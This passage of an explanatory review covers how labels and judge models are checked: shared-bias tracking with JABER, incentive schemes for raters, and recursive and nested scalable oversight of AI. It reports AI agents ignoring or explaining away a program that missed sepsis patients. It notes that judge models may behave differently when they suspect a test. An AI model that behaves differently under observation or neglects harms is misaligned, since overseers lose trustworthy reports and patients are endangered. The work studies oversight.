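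These methods also assume that new pairs resemble the calibration set. Jung and colleagues calibrated on answers from some chatbots, tested on answers from others, and still met their targets in over 90% of runs. But both groups came from the same website, so this was a mild test. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025), larger changes, such as medical images from a different hospital, made classifiers "over-confidently wrong". The threshold search also assumes that disagreement falls as confidence rises. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) finds that this assumption can fail when a judge picks the best of many answers instead of the better of two.

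Escalation can bring in new evidence as well as a new judge. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026), a judge model with low confidence searches the web and tries again before abstaining. On one set of factual questions, with a 20% error limit, searching raised the share of answers that a small Qwen3 model could mark from 7% to 82%. Searching lowered the judge's confidence in 14% to 29% of cases, and a second threshold withheld those judgments.

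### Tracking the label and the bias together

A confidence threshold can't distinguish correct labels from those that pass because the judges share a bias. JABER, the method Yang and colleagues built for this problem, accounts for both possibilities. It starts with an existing label and selects one action at a time. The costs below come from the simulations.

| Action | What happens | Cost |
|---|---|---|
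| Accept | The current label becomes final | 0, plus 20 or 80 if it is wrong |
| Inspect | Another judge passes or fails the current label | 1 |
| Relabel | A rater gives a new label, which replaces the current one if they differ | 3 |
| Arbitrate | A more reliable rater gives the final label | 8, plus 20 or 80 if it is wrong |
| Leave unresolved | The item gets no label | 10 or 20 |

With one possible bias, JABER keeps four probabilities, for a right or wrong label with the bias active or inactive. It assumes that the bias stays the same throughout the checks on an item. The probability that an inspection passes the label is

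P(pass) = σ(w + ud) if the label is right, and σ(−w + ud) if it is wrong

where σ is the function from the reward model's training rule. The number w measures how well the inspection separates right labels from wrong ones, u is 1 if the bias is active and 0 if it isn't, and d measures how strongly the bias pushes towards a pass. For a bias towards long answers, d would be positive if the current label favours the longer answer and negative if it favours the shorter one. With several biases, their pushes add up.

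Suppose the label has a 70% chance of being right, the bias has a 20% chance of being active, and these start out independent. Let w be 1 and d be 2.

| State | Before inspection | Chance of a pass | After one pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, bias inactive | 56% | 73% | 63% |
| Right, bias active | 14% | 95% | 20% |
| Wrong, bias inactive | 24% | 27% | 10% |
| Wrong, bias active | 6% | 73% | 7% |

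JABER calculates the last column by multiplying each starting probability by the chance of a pass and rescaling the results to add up to 100%. One pass raises the probability that the label is right from 70% to 83%.

### Why more inspections can stop helping

Now suppose the label is wrong and the bias is active. A method that ignores the bias treats each pass as independent evidence. If b is its probability that the label is right, each pass adds w to the log-odds, ln(b/(1 − b)), and each fail subtracts w. The wrong label passes with probability σ(d − w), so the average change per inspection is

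w(2σ(d − w) − 1)

This is positive when d is greater than w, because the wrong label then passes more often than it fails. Over many inspections, the log-odds rise without limit and b approaches 100%.

JABER avoids this false certainty but can't discover the error either. A wrong label with the bias active passes 73% of the time, exactly as often as a right label with the bias inactive. Every result therefore changes both probabilities by the same factor, and their ratio stays at 56 to 6. The other two states predict different pass rates, so their probabilities shrink towards zero. Confidence in the label approaches 0.56/(0.56 + 0.06), or about 90%. In general, if b₀ is the starting probability that the label is right and ρ the starting probability that the bias is active, the limit is

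b₀(1 − ρ) / (b₀(1 − ρ) + (1 − b₀)ρ)

The next table compares the two methods when the wrong label passes at about its expected rate.

| Inspections | Passes | Confidence if passes are independent | Confidence with JABER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 70% | 70% |
| 1 | 1 | 86% | 83% |
| 10 | 7 | 99.2% | 89.8% |
| 100 | 73 | over 99.9999% | 90.3% |

The 90% limit is reasonable only if the bias is active on about 20% of such items. If it were active on 50%, the limit would be 70%, no higher than the starting value. Inspecting the same item again can't show which percentage is right.

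The two states have the same pass rate only when d is twice w, but values of d close to that are almost as bad. If d were 2.2, the biased wrong label would pass 77% of the time and an unbiased right one 73%. It would take around 600 inspections, on average, to shift the odds between the two states by a factor of ten.

Yang and colleagues found a similar pattern with real judges on the deliberately misleading pairs in LLMBar. Further judges supported the initial choice 68.5% of the time when it was wrong and 68.8% when it was right. The comparison is rough because only 18 of the initial choices were wrong, but on these figures a developer would learn almost nothing from another pass about whether the initial choice was right.

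### When a fresh label helps

A fresh label can help distinguish an unbiased right label from a biased wrong one if its source is less exposed to the bias, relative to its skill, than the inspections are. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, a new label agrees with an unbiased right label 77% of the time but with a biased wrong one only 40% of the time. If confidence in the original label starts at 90%, agreement would raise it to 95% and disagreement would lower it to 78%. Yang and colleagues prove that whenever the two explanations predict different rates of agreement, a fresh label shifts confidence towards the true one on average. If the new rater is as biased as the inspectors relative to their skill, relabelling stops helping at the same point as further inspection.

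JABER's rule here is awkward because a new label that disagrees always replaces the old one, even if the old one is still more likely to be right. In this example, the system would keep a label with only a 22% chance of being right, and recovering would require paying for more work.

A new label must also save more than it costs. If a wrong label costs 80, accepting a label at 90% confidence has an expected cost of 7.7. Relabelling once, at a cost of 3, and then choosing the likelier label would raise the total to about 10.7, because the original label would remain likelier even if the new one disagreed. Knowing about a bias saves money only when it changes the developer's decision, and here JABER would accept the label, just as a method that ignored the bias would.

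JABER chooses an action by working backwards. It calculates the expected cost of stopping after every possible sequence of results, then uses those figures to calculate expected costs at the step before, and so on back to the present. It needs all four probabilities because the overall chances that the label is right and that the bias is active aren't enough to determine the best action. Suppose both chances are 50%. If the label is almost certainly wrong when the bias is active and right when it isn't, inspection reveals almost nothing, and relabelling is the first step with the lowest expected cost. If the label is instead almost certainly right when the bias is active and wrong when it isn't, right labels pass inspection 95% of the time and wrong ones 27%, so inspection is the best choice.

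### What the planning saves

The savings in simulation were modest. Across 25 settings with one bias and a high cost for errors, JABER's expected cost was on average 4.65% lower than that of a version that tracked the label and the bias separately, with savings ranging from 0.6% to 13.2%. In another set of simulations with high error costs, planning several steps ahead saved 10.05% compared with planning only one.

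The plan with the lowest cost can leave more errors. In one setting with two possible biases, labels that were 70% likely to be right and a penalty of 20 per error, JABER's lowest-cost plan was to accept every label unchecked. Ignoring the bias raised the cost by about 5% but reduced the share of items accepted with a wrong label from 30% to 18.5%. A developer who wants few errors has to set the penalty high enough to justify the checks.

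Yang and colleagues also tested JABER with real models on FEVER, a set of factual claims that Wikipedia supports or refutes. They gave 32 of 40 claims the right initial label and eight the wrong one, and wrote each claim a background note that might be misleading. A small Qwen model inspected the labels and a larger one relabelled claims, and both were given the note. A DeepSeek model arbitrated without it. The costs below are averages per claim, in thousandths of a Chinese yuan.

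| Method | Wrong final labels | Model fees | Fees plus error penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| JABER | 0 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Best sequence of checks fixed in advance | 0 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Label and bias tracked separately | 0 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Planning one step ahead | 0 | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| Relabel, then arbitrate if the labels differ | 0 | 1.27 | 1.27 |
| Ignoring the shared bias | 1 | 0.58 | 2.05 |
| Always relabel | 1 | 0.67 | 2.14 |

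JABER saved 2.67% compared with tracking the label and the bias separately, and 17% compared with planning one step ahead. Its large advantage over the method that ignores the bias comes from a single claim, where the penalty for that method's error outweighed its lower fees. Zero errors in 40 claims is also compatible with a true error rate of up to about 7%. Yang and colleagues also used JABER's model to choose a fixed sequence of checks that could stop early. This sequence took the same steps as JABER on all 40 claims, so adapting the order of checks to each result added nothing here.

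One claim concerned the publication date of *The Hobbit*. The initial label was right, but the background note gave a date one day too late. An inspection rejected the label, and relabelling replaced it with the wrong one. JABER estimated that the new label was 76% likely to be right but still sent the claim to arbitration, where the DeepSeek model restored the right label. This correction depended on an arbitrator that hadn't seen the note, which the researchers could arrange because they had created the bias themselves.

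The rankings also depended on the penalties for wrong and unresolved labels. When Yang and colleagues lowered these penalties, JABER cost 19% more than the version that tracked the label and the bias separately.

JABER's proofs assume that the developer knows how accurate each kind of check is, how strongly each bias affects it and how common the bias is. In simulation, errors of 20% in the assumed strength of the biases or 40% in their frequency raised JABER's cost by a median of only 0.17% and at most by 4.19%. Small calibration sets caused more trouble on real data. In a test on health questions, JABER estimated from 20 examples that relabelling would be right 73% of the time, and so left every item unresolved. Relabelling was actually right 80% of the time, and at low prices relabelling everything would have cost less.

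The developer also has to name each bias in advance and estimate how often wrong labels pass when that bias is active. That estimate requires known examples of the errors the bias causes, and raters who share the bias can't supply them.

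## Why a checker would do the work

JABER and similar planning methods assume a fixed accuracy for each kind of check, but a real reviewer's accuracy also depends on how hard they try. In the running example, a reviewer who accepts all 10,000 labels without reading them is correct on 8,000, and the log shows only that they raised no objections.

Honest error and lack of effort can produce the same accuracy. Suppose one annotator reads every pair carefully and misjudges 20% of them. Another could judge every pair correctly but reads only 60% and guesses on the rest. Both are right 80% of the time. The careful annotator needs a clearer guideline, better tools or new evidence, while the guesser needs a reason to read every pair. Money alone may do little to reduce honest error. Even when offered a bonus for right answers, Recchia's freelancers grew more confident in the model's wrong answers.

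Careless labels can be systematically wrong. A rater who always chooses the longer answer works as fast as one who chooses at random, but their errors all fall on pairs where the shorter answer is better.

### Seeded items and bonuses

Developers can use seeded items to reward effort as well as to measure accuracy. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) analyses a contract that pays annotators a base wage, plus a bonus if the company's estimate of their effort from n seeded items passes a test. Annotators know the rule in advance and adjust their effort to it, so extra seeded items help more slowly than they would in an ordinary statistical test. The gap between the company's outcome and what it could achieve by observing effort directly shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n). Increasing the number of seeded items from 25 to 100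 cuts this gap by a little more than half.

The theory suggests that seeded items should have highly certain answers, because a "wrong" answer is weak evidence of low effort if careful people could also give it. The items should also have the same format as ordinary ones so that annotators can't tell them apart. Liu and colleagues used a reward model to help choose such items from preference data and tested them on workers recruited through the site Prolific. The items revealed annotators' behavior better than traditional attention checks, which tell people which option to select.

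Items with very certain answers mostly test attention. An annotator can pass them all and still misjudge difficult pairs. If the reward model that helps choose the items scores long answers too highly, the items may also include few pairs that would reveal the same bias in an annotator.

Annotators also have a reason to find out which items are seeded. *Incentives for Truthful Evaluations* (de Alfaro, Faella and colleagues, 2017) points out that they can do this by comparing their tasks. If a developer shows the same 50 seeded pairs to everyone and each ordinary pair to only one annotator, any pair that two annotators both remember must be seeded. Students who grade one another's homework can easily compare tasks, because they talk to each other and remember distinctive assignments. A developer can make seeded pairs harder to spot by replacing them often and giving some ordinary pairs to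 several annotators.

Checco, Bates and Demartini found in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* that workers who knew which items were probably seeded test items spent more time on those but didn't neglect the rest. The case for seeding test items is weaker for judge models that can suspect a test, because they may behave differently on items they take to be ordinary.

### Paying raters to agree

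Peer prediction methods pay raters based on how their answers compare with other raters' answers, so the developer doesn't need an answer key. In the simplest version, two annotators each earn $1 whenever their labels match. If both work and are independently right 80% of the time, they match on 68% of pairs. An annotator who always answers A while the other works matches on only 50%. So when one annotator works, the other earns an average of 18 cents more per pair by working too, which is worthwhile if the effort costs them less than that.

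But if both annotators always answer A, they match on every pair and earn more than honest annotators without reading anything. Neither can gain by being the only one to start working, so both always answering A is a Nash equilibrium.

Paying reviewers to agree with each other works even less well, because most labels are right. In the running example, two reviewers who each catch 70% of wrong labels and reject 10% of right ones agree on 77.2% of the labels. A reviewer who accepts everything agrees with one of them on 78%, and so earns slightly more than by checking the labels, even when the other reviewer is honest.

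Some methods make empty agreement less appealing. In the Bayesian Truth Serum, as de Alfaro and colleagues explain, raters also predict how others will answer, and they are rewarded for answers that are more common than people predicted. The equilibrium that pays raters the most is then the one where they answer honestly, but each rater has to supply a forecast as well as a label.

Simple payments for agreement also penalize annotators who notice a shared bias and don't follow it. An annotator who knows that most others favour long answers earns more by choosing the long answer, even if they can see that the short one is better.

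### A tree of workers

De Alfaro and colleagues designed a scheme in which honest work is the only equilibrium. They describe each worker's choice with an effort function f(e), the cost of keeping the error rate on a task down to e. The cost rises as e falls, and it rises faster the closer e gets to zero. Suppose a worker labels k pairs, a supervisor checks one of them with probability p, and the worker pays a penalty C if that label is wrong. The worker's expected loss is

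L(e) = k f(e) + e p C

The worker reduces errors until a further reduction would cost more in effort than it saves in penalties. If f′ is the slope of f, which is negative, the worker keeps the error rate below a limit ε when

p > −f′(ε) k / C

For example, suppose f(e) = ln(1/(2e)) cents. Guessing between two options then costs nothing, and each halving of the error rate costs another 0.7 cents per pair. With ten pairs per worker, a 10% limit on the error rate and a $5 penalty, the supervisor must check each worker with a probability above 20%. That means checking more than 200 workers out of 1,000, or more than 2,000 out of 10,000. A larger penalty would lower the percentage, but the number of checks would still grow in proportion to the workforce.

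De Alfaro and colleagues avoid this growth by arranging the workers in a tree. In the running example, 1,000 workers label ten pairs each. Above them, 100 workers also label ten pairs each, one taken at random from each of ten workers below. Ten more workers do the same for those 100, and the supervisor labels one pair from each of the ten. A worker receives the penalty if their label on the shared pair differs from their superior's, but doesn't know which pair that is. The tree needs 11,110 judgements, only ten of them from the supervisor. With 100,000 pairs, the tree would need another layer of workers, but the supervisor would still label ten pairs. Unlike Argonaut's reviewers, the workers in the upper layers do the same task as everyone else.

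The superior can also be wrong. Let e_w be the superior's error rate, and suppose the two workers make independent mistakes on pairs with two options. A wrong label brings the penalty when the superior is right, with probability 1 − e_w. A right label brings it when the superior is wrong, with probability e_w. A mistake therefore costs the worker (1 − 2e_w)C more than a right answer. If the superior's error rate is below ε, the worker's best choice is also below ε, provided that

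C ≥ −f′(ε) k / (1 − 2ε)

Because the supervisor is accurate, the workers in the top layer have a reason to be accurate, which gives the workers below them the same reason, and so on down the tree. In the example, the formula requires a penalty of at least $1.25. The table shows the error rates that workers would choose under a supervisor who makes no mistakes.

| Penalty | Layer 1 (top) | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 7 |
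|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.25 | 8.0% | 9.5% | 9.9% | 10.0% |
| $1.00 | 10.0% | 12.5% | 13.3% | 13.8% |
| $0.70 | 14.3% | 20.0% | 23.8% | 50% (guessing) |

At $1.25, the error rate approaches 10% but never reaches it. At 70 cents, carelessness in each layer weakens the penalty for mistakes in the next, until the workers in layer 7 just guess. A tree with ten branches per worker would need 100 million pairs to reach seven layers, so the people running a smaller project might not notice the problem.

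The scheme also requires workers to know their layer but not which pair they share with their superior. In the example, only ten of the 1,110 workers report to the supervisor. If nobody knew their layer and everyone else always answered A, a worker would have about a 99% chance of having a superior who answers A, so the easiest choice would be to answer A too. Workers who know they are in the top layer have a reason to work, and those below can predict that the top layer will work.

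The scheme allows for differences in skill if workers are proficient on average, but it can't make a worker accurate if the effort required outweighs the penalty. It also requires each pair to have one right answer. Two workers who meet the 10% standard still disagree on 18% of pairs, so each would lose over 20 cents on average, and their base pay has to cover that loss. De Alfaro and colleagues offer proofs rather than a trial, and real workers may not reason through several layers of other people's incentives.

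### Inheriting the superior's bias

Workers in the tree earn more by matching their superior, whether or not the superior is right. De Alfaro and colleagues also describe a version for numerical scores, in which the penalty is c times the squared difference between the worker's score and the superior's. If their biases are b_u and b_w and their random errors have variances σ_u² and σ_w², the expected penalty is

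c(σ_u² + σ_w² + (b_u − b_w)²)

The penalty is lowest when the worker's bias equals the superior's. If the superior adds one point to long answers, an unbiased worker incurs an extra penalty of c on average for each long answer compared, while a worker who also adds a point incurs no extra penalty. Workers in the next layer down face the same choice, so a bias at the top can reach the bottom without shrinking. The theorem about scores rules out this shared bias, the kind that matters most here, by assuming that the supervisor is unbiased and that the workers' own biases average zero.

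The same thing can happen with two-option labels. Suppose a superior is right only 40% of the time when the shorter answer is better, like the annotators in the earlier clustered example. On those pairs, a worker is penalised 60% of the time for a right label and 40% of the time for a wrong one, so a worker who can recognise them would do better to label them wrongly. An unbiased supervisor would give the top layer a reason to resist the bias, but the shorter answer would be better in only about two of the supervisor's ten pairs, and the workers might never realise what the supervisor wanted.

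### Planting faults for a monitor to find

An employer can also test a monitor by creating faults. *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2012) proposes such a contract. Rahman's 2010 working paper explains it with Ann, a restaurant owner, who pays Bob to compare the money in the till with the night's bills. If she pays a bonus for reporting a mismatch, Bob can report one without counting. If she pays the same whatever he reports, he has no reason to lie, but no reason to count either.

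To solve this, Ann secretly takes money from the till on some nights. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he doesn't. He has to count the money to know which report will earn his wage.

A developer could test reviewers in the same way by showing them both right and wrong labels on pairs with known answers. If 10% of these seeded labels are wrong, the developer, adapting Rahman's formula, pays $1/0.9, or $1.11, for accepting a right label and $1/0.1, or $10, for rejecting a wrong one. A reviewer who accepts everything or rejects everything earns an average of $1 per seeded label, while a perfect reviewer earns $2. Careful work adds d − f dollars to the $1 average, where d is the catch rate and f the false rejection rate, so the reviewer with rates of 70% and 10% gains 60 cents. If only 1% of the seeded labels were wrong, the gain would be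 the same, but the developer would have to pay $100 for each catch. Rahman acknowledges that very rare tests can require unrealistically large payments.

Ann's contract would work badly on ordinary labels. If a waiter stole money on a night when Ann took none, Bob would lose his wage for reporting the theft. The running example has 2,000 wrong labels that nobody seeded, so the developer should tie this payment only to seeded labels.

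Employers already use similar tests. Rahman describes how US airport security puts images of bombs on screeners' monitors, and how police departments have dropped wallets of marked money near officers to see whether they hand them in.

Rahman also argues that an employer doesn't need an endless series of monitors. The employer can test for a monitor's shortcut if it would change the monitor's reports in some situation the employer can arrange. If no situation would reveal the shortcut, it detects other workers' misconduct as well as proper monitoring would. But a developer can plant only errors they know about, so a reviewer who favours longer answers may pass every test built from factual errors.

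The contract also fails if someone tells Bob what Ann did. Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, considers guardians who watch one another in a chain, have no ethical motives and can make corrupt deals with their neighbours. Under those assumptions, monitoring is impossible unless rewards or punishments have no upper limit.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

A field experiment in India tested several of these incentives together. The state of Gujarat requires factories with high pollution potential to hire an auditor every year to measure their emissions. The factories chose and paid their own auditors, so auditors could win business by being lenient. A proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000 rupees, but factories reported paying about 24,000, so some auditors probably weren't taking all the measurements.

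Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator to change the audit system for a randomly chosen half of 473 plants (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). They assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeated ones. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

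At plants under the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed pollution within the legal limit. For one air pollutant, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit, while the repeated readings showed that 59% exceeded it. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the plants with the highest readings. Duflo and colleagues think these plants reduced emissions because they expected the regulator to receive more reliable reports.

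Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules. Their skills were the same under both systems, so this is strong evidence that the old reports were wrong mainly because of incentives rather than honest error.

The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because the treated plants received them as a package. Duflo and colleagues have weaker, non-experimental evidence that paying auditors for accuracy improved reporting in the second year. Some false reporting remained under the new system. For the same air pollutant, 39% of auditors' readings fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the repeated readings.

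A labelling company that chooses and pays the auditor of its own labels creates a similar conflict of interest. The developer could choose the auditor instead and pay a fixed fee that covers the cost of careful work. Paying auditors for accuracy is harder to apply to preference labels, because a second auditor has only their own judgement, whereas the colleges could measure the same smoke again with an instrument. Paying the first auditor to match the second would reward them for adopting the second's bias.

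### When models share the work

A developer can train a judge model with a reward for matching the layer above, in place of the wages a human rater would get, but the judge may then learn that layer's mistakes along with its standards. How the developer divides the work can also change how much checking the models do.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single AI agents, models that can use tools and act over many steps, with teams of nine agents running on the same model. Each team had a project manager and eight programmers. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. They were told the program must catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both. In another, they built a news recommender that had to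 balance avoiding misinformation against attracting views.

The safety score was the share of sepsis cases caught or the share of recommended articles that weren't misinformation. The table shows how many percentage points higher the single agent's score was than the team's.

| Model | Sepsis program | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 59.5 | 3.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 35.7 | 16.6 |
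| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.8 | 12.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 4.7 | 14.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.9 | 13.8 |

A model's gap on one task was a poor guide to its gap on the other, and more capable models didn't consistently have smaller gaps.

Srinivasan and colleagues had a judge model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the finished program on real data, noticed harmful results and tried to fix them. Teams tended to do these things less than single agents did. Some agents saw that the program was missing patients but ignored it, explained it away or said that another agent should fix it. The researchers call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on why people in groups fail to help in emergencies. Staying within an assigned task is often sensible, but here it could leave nobody responsible for the whole program.

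On the sepsis task, differences in testing, noticing and fixing accounted for 84% of the average gap between teams and single agents. On the news task, they accounted for only 16%, which could be due to chance. Neither figure shows that these behaviours caused the gap, because the researchers observed them without assigning them. The judge model also received each run's final result before it read the transcripts, which could have influenced its coding, though it had to quote evidence for each behaviour it recorded.

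Adding reviewers didn't reliably close the gap. Srinivasan and colleagues tried giving each programmer a dedicated reviewer, having programmers review one another, and having the manager review everything. They tested each arrangement with and without instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety didn't reliably help either.

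Naming one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, worked better. On average, it raised the share of sepsis cases caught by 26 points over the ordinary team, compared with 24 points for the single agent. Adding a written safety specification increased the gain to 32 points. On the news task, the lead alone added 1.5 points and the lead with the specification added 8.5, compared with 12.4 for the single agent.

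The experiments used only Claude models and didn't include labelling. Catching more sepsis cases also cost more, so some of the gap reflects a different trade-off between detection and cost. But the team members ran on the same model as the single agent, so a weaker model can't explain their lower scores.

An annotator in a labelling pipeline might leave doubtful pairs to the reviewer, and the reviewer might rely on the auditor. A developer could make one rater responsible for the finished dataset, with authority to re-examine any label and send it back. That rater could do the checks that each layer had left to another, but wouldn't correct a bias shared with the other raters.

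## Can checking the checkers be repeated upward?

A rater who is responsible for a whole dataset also makes mistakes, so a developer might want someone to check that rater, and someone else to check the checker. De Alfaro and colleagues designed one such chain, a tree of workers, but it needs a supervisor at the top who can judge any pair accurately. Scalable oversight is for cases where no such supervisor exists. A person who can't judge the work might still be able to judge a critique of it, or a critique of that critique.

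### The argument for recursive oversight

The case for building such chains has five premises:

- Checking an answer is easier than producing one.
- Judging a critique is easier than writing one.
- Each further level is easier again, so a long enough chain reaches a question that a person can judge.
- The levels don't share their errors, so each level has a fair chance of catching what the previous one missed.
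- The base is trustworthy, meaning that the person whose judgement the chain rests on gets it right.

If judging doesn't get easier at each level, the person at the end of the chain faces a question as hard as the original one. If checkers at different levels make the same errors, they can all approve the same wrong answer. If the person is wrong, training passes the mistake on to every model in the chain.

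### What a critique leaves out

For some problems, checking an answer is easier than producing one. Finding the prime factors of a very large number can take more computing power than anyone has, but multiplying the factors to check them takes a moment. A checker less skilled than the producer can still be useful. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) found that a stronger model improved its answers after reading critiques by a weaker one. Poor critiques reduced the benefit, and with the worst ones the stronger model solved slightly fewer problems in 16 attempts than it did alone.

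For other problems, checking saves little work. Someone who checks a preference label has to read the same two answers as the annotator. The difficulty also depends on the verdict, because a checker can reject a proof after finding one faulty step but has to go through every step to confirm that it is right.

Judging a critique can be easier than writing one because the judge knows where to look, but this helps only with the faults the critique mentions. In the running example, the reviewer who catches 70% of wrong labels and rejects 10% of right ones objects to 2,200 labels, and 800 of these objections are mistaken. Suppose the reviewer gives a reason for each objection, and a second reviewer checks those reasons without error. The second reviewer throws out all 800 mistaken objections, which leaves 600 wrong labels instead of 1,400. The first reviewer never objected to those 600, so there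 is no critique of them to judge. To find them, someone would have to repeat the original task on the 7,800 labels that the first reviewer accepted.

### An experiment with critiques of critiques

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested whether people do better at each successive level of critique. They recruited 32 graduates, most of them experienced annotators, and gave them five tests of 64 multiple-choice questions. Participants first answered a question and explained their reasoning. A critic then read two of these answers and gave a verdict on the question. At the next level, a participant read both answers and two critiques before giving a verdict.

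| Test | First answer | Critique | Critique of critiques | Vote of three critics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1% | 58.1% | 60.9% | 60.8% |
| Mathematics | 66.3% | 82.5% | 90.6% | 86.6% |
| Chinese reading | 71.6% | 78.7% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| Shape puzzles | 65.0% | 75.0% | 79.7% | 77.1% |
| Civil service exam | 69.7% | 84.4% | 85.9% | 84.9% |

Accuracy rose at every level on every test. But participants at higher levels also had more of other people's work to use, so they might have done better even if their task was no easier. The last column adjusts for this. A critique of critiques takes five pieces of work (two answers, two critiques and the final verdict), and so does a vote of three critics who have read the same two answers. The critique of critiques scored 4.0 points higher than that vote in mathematics and 2.6 higher on the shape puzzles, but at most 1.0 higher on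 the other three tests, which is less than the 1.6 points that one question is worth.

Wen and colleagues added a third level of critique on two tests. Accuracy reached 67.2% in English and 93.8% in mathematics, compared with 63.3% and 91.2% for the best vote at equal effort. Each gain again amounts to fewer than three questions.

In mathematics, the people who judged the critiques scored 90.6%, while a simple tally of the earlier verdicts would have scored 81.3%, so they did more than count verdicts. On four of the five tests, they also worked faster than the people who gave first answers, and they felt more confident on all five. An easier task could explain both effects, but so could anchoring on the verdicts they had just read. Everyone in this chain was trying to be right, so the experiment provides little evidence about critiques written to mislead.

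In a second experiment, Qwen2.5 models wrote the answers and the lower levels of critique, and people gave only the final verdict. The questions were harder, and the models answered them better than the participants did. The table shows the participants' accuracy.

| Test and model | Unaided | Critique | Critique of critiques | Third level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, smaller model | 44% | 53% | 56% | 55% |
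| Mathematics, larger model | 44% | 69% | 70% | 66% |
| English, smaller model | 34% | 59% | 67% | 64% |
| English, larger model | 34% | 67% | 64% | 72% |

In 10 of the 12 cases where people judged a model's work, they were more accurate than the model had been at the level below. This is encouraging, because they would have done worse without help. But accuracy fell at the third level in three of the four settings. The drops were small, between one and three questions if these tests also had 64 questions, so they don't show that a third level does harm. Still, they give a developer little reason to expect a fourth or fifth level to help.

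Wen and colleagues also removed every question that a model always got right or always got wrong. A chain of a model's critiques is most likely to mislead a person on questions the model always gets wrong, so the experiment left out the hardest cases for this kind of oversight.

### When the levels share their errors

Wen and colleagues also ran chains made up only of models, and in these they recorded the inputs each critic received. When both inputs were right, Qwen2.5-14B gave the right answer 97% to 99% of the time, depending on the level. When one was right and one was wrong, it gave the right answer 52% to 56% of the time. When both were wrong, it gave the right answer in only 1.1% of cases at the first level, 1.6% at the second and 1.3% at the third. Google's Gemma 2 9B gave the right answer in 13.6% of these cases at the first level, but in only 2.7% at the third.

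The critics could reject both inputs, but they almost always accepted an error that the inputs shared. Adding levels couldn't fix this, because each new critic received the same shared error with more support for it. The critics were small models from 2024, and stronger ones are much better at finding faults. However, Goel and colleagues found that more accurate models also tend to make more similar mistakes.

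*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) gives two reasons to expect shared errors in AI-produced research, and both also apply to labelling. Models may share weights, training data and training methods, which makes their outputs more alike than those of different people. Training also removes the mistakes that reviewers notice, so those that remain are mostly ones reviewers tend to miss.

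The second effect can weaken a human layer even if the people in it work as well as ever. Beck and colleagues found that people caught 82% of spelling errors and 31% of errors in applying the rules. At those rates, people would catch about 57% of the errors of a model that made equal numbers of each. If training then penalised the model for the errors they caught, until nine in ten of the remaining errors concerned the rules, the same people would catch only 36% of the remaining errors.

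### Training judges with meta-judges

Developers can also use the upper levels of a chain to train the lower ones. An early example is Meta-Rewarding, which Wu and colleagues introduced in 2024 and Silva and colleagues describe in their survey. A single Llama model writes answers, judges each one several times, and then, as a meta-judge, compares two of its own judgements of the same answer. Developers use the preferred answers to train the model's writing and the preferred judgements to train its judging.

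The model's win rate rose from 22.9% to 39.4% on AlpacaEval 2 and from 20.6% to 29.1% on Arena-Hard, two tests of chatbots. Both use a GPT-4 model as the judge, so they can't show whether the trained model picked up preferences that GPT-4 shares. The method also produced a bias at the top level, where the meta-judge favoured longer judgements, and Wu and colleagues had to correct for this.

In Self-Rationalization, a later method that Trivedi and colleagues published in 2024, a model writes several judgements with reasons and learns from the better ones. The developer can pick the better ones using known right answers instead of a meta-judge's opinion, which gives the chain a source of correction outside the model. In 2025, Ma and colleagues found that meta-judges were about as biased as ordinary judges overall, though they showed modestly less position bias.

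In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a verifier to find faults in mathematical proofs. The verifier sometimes reported faults that did not exist, so DeepSeek added "meta-verification", which checks whether the reported faults are real. The verifier then helped train a model that writes proofs. As the proofs became harder to check, DeepSeek used more computing power for verification and turned the results into new training labels, without human annotators.

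Meta-verification suits the problem of invented faults because the next level can examine each fault the verifier wrote down. It lowers the false rejection rate much more directly than it raises the catch rate.

### Nested oversight

The chains described so far apply several levels of critique to one piece of work. Nested scalable oversight instead uses a chain of models. A trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted supervisor of an even stronger one. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimated how often such a chain would succeed.

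They treat each step as a game between an overseer and the model it supervises, and give both players Elo ratings, the system that chess uses. If the supervised model's rating in the game is D points above the overseer's, the overseer wins with probability

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

Every step has to succeed, so the chance for the whole chain is the product of the chances at each step.

Suppose the final model is 400 points more capable than the first overseer, and the developer divides this gap into equal steps. Suppose also that each extra point of general capability adds one point to a model's rating in either role (a slope of 1). If two models are equally capable, each wins half the time in an even game, but the overseer wins 91% of the time in a game that favours it by 400 points.

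| Steps | Success in an even game | Success when the game favours the overseer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 5.8% | 57.7% |
| 3 | 3.2% | 55.7% |
| 4 | 1.7% | 52.0% |

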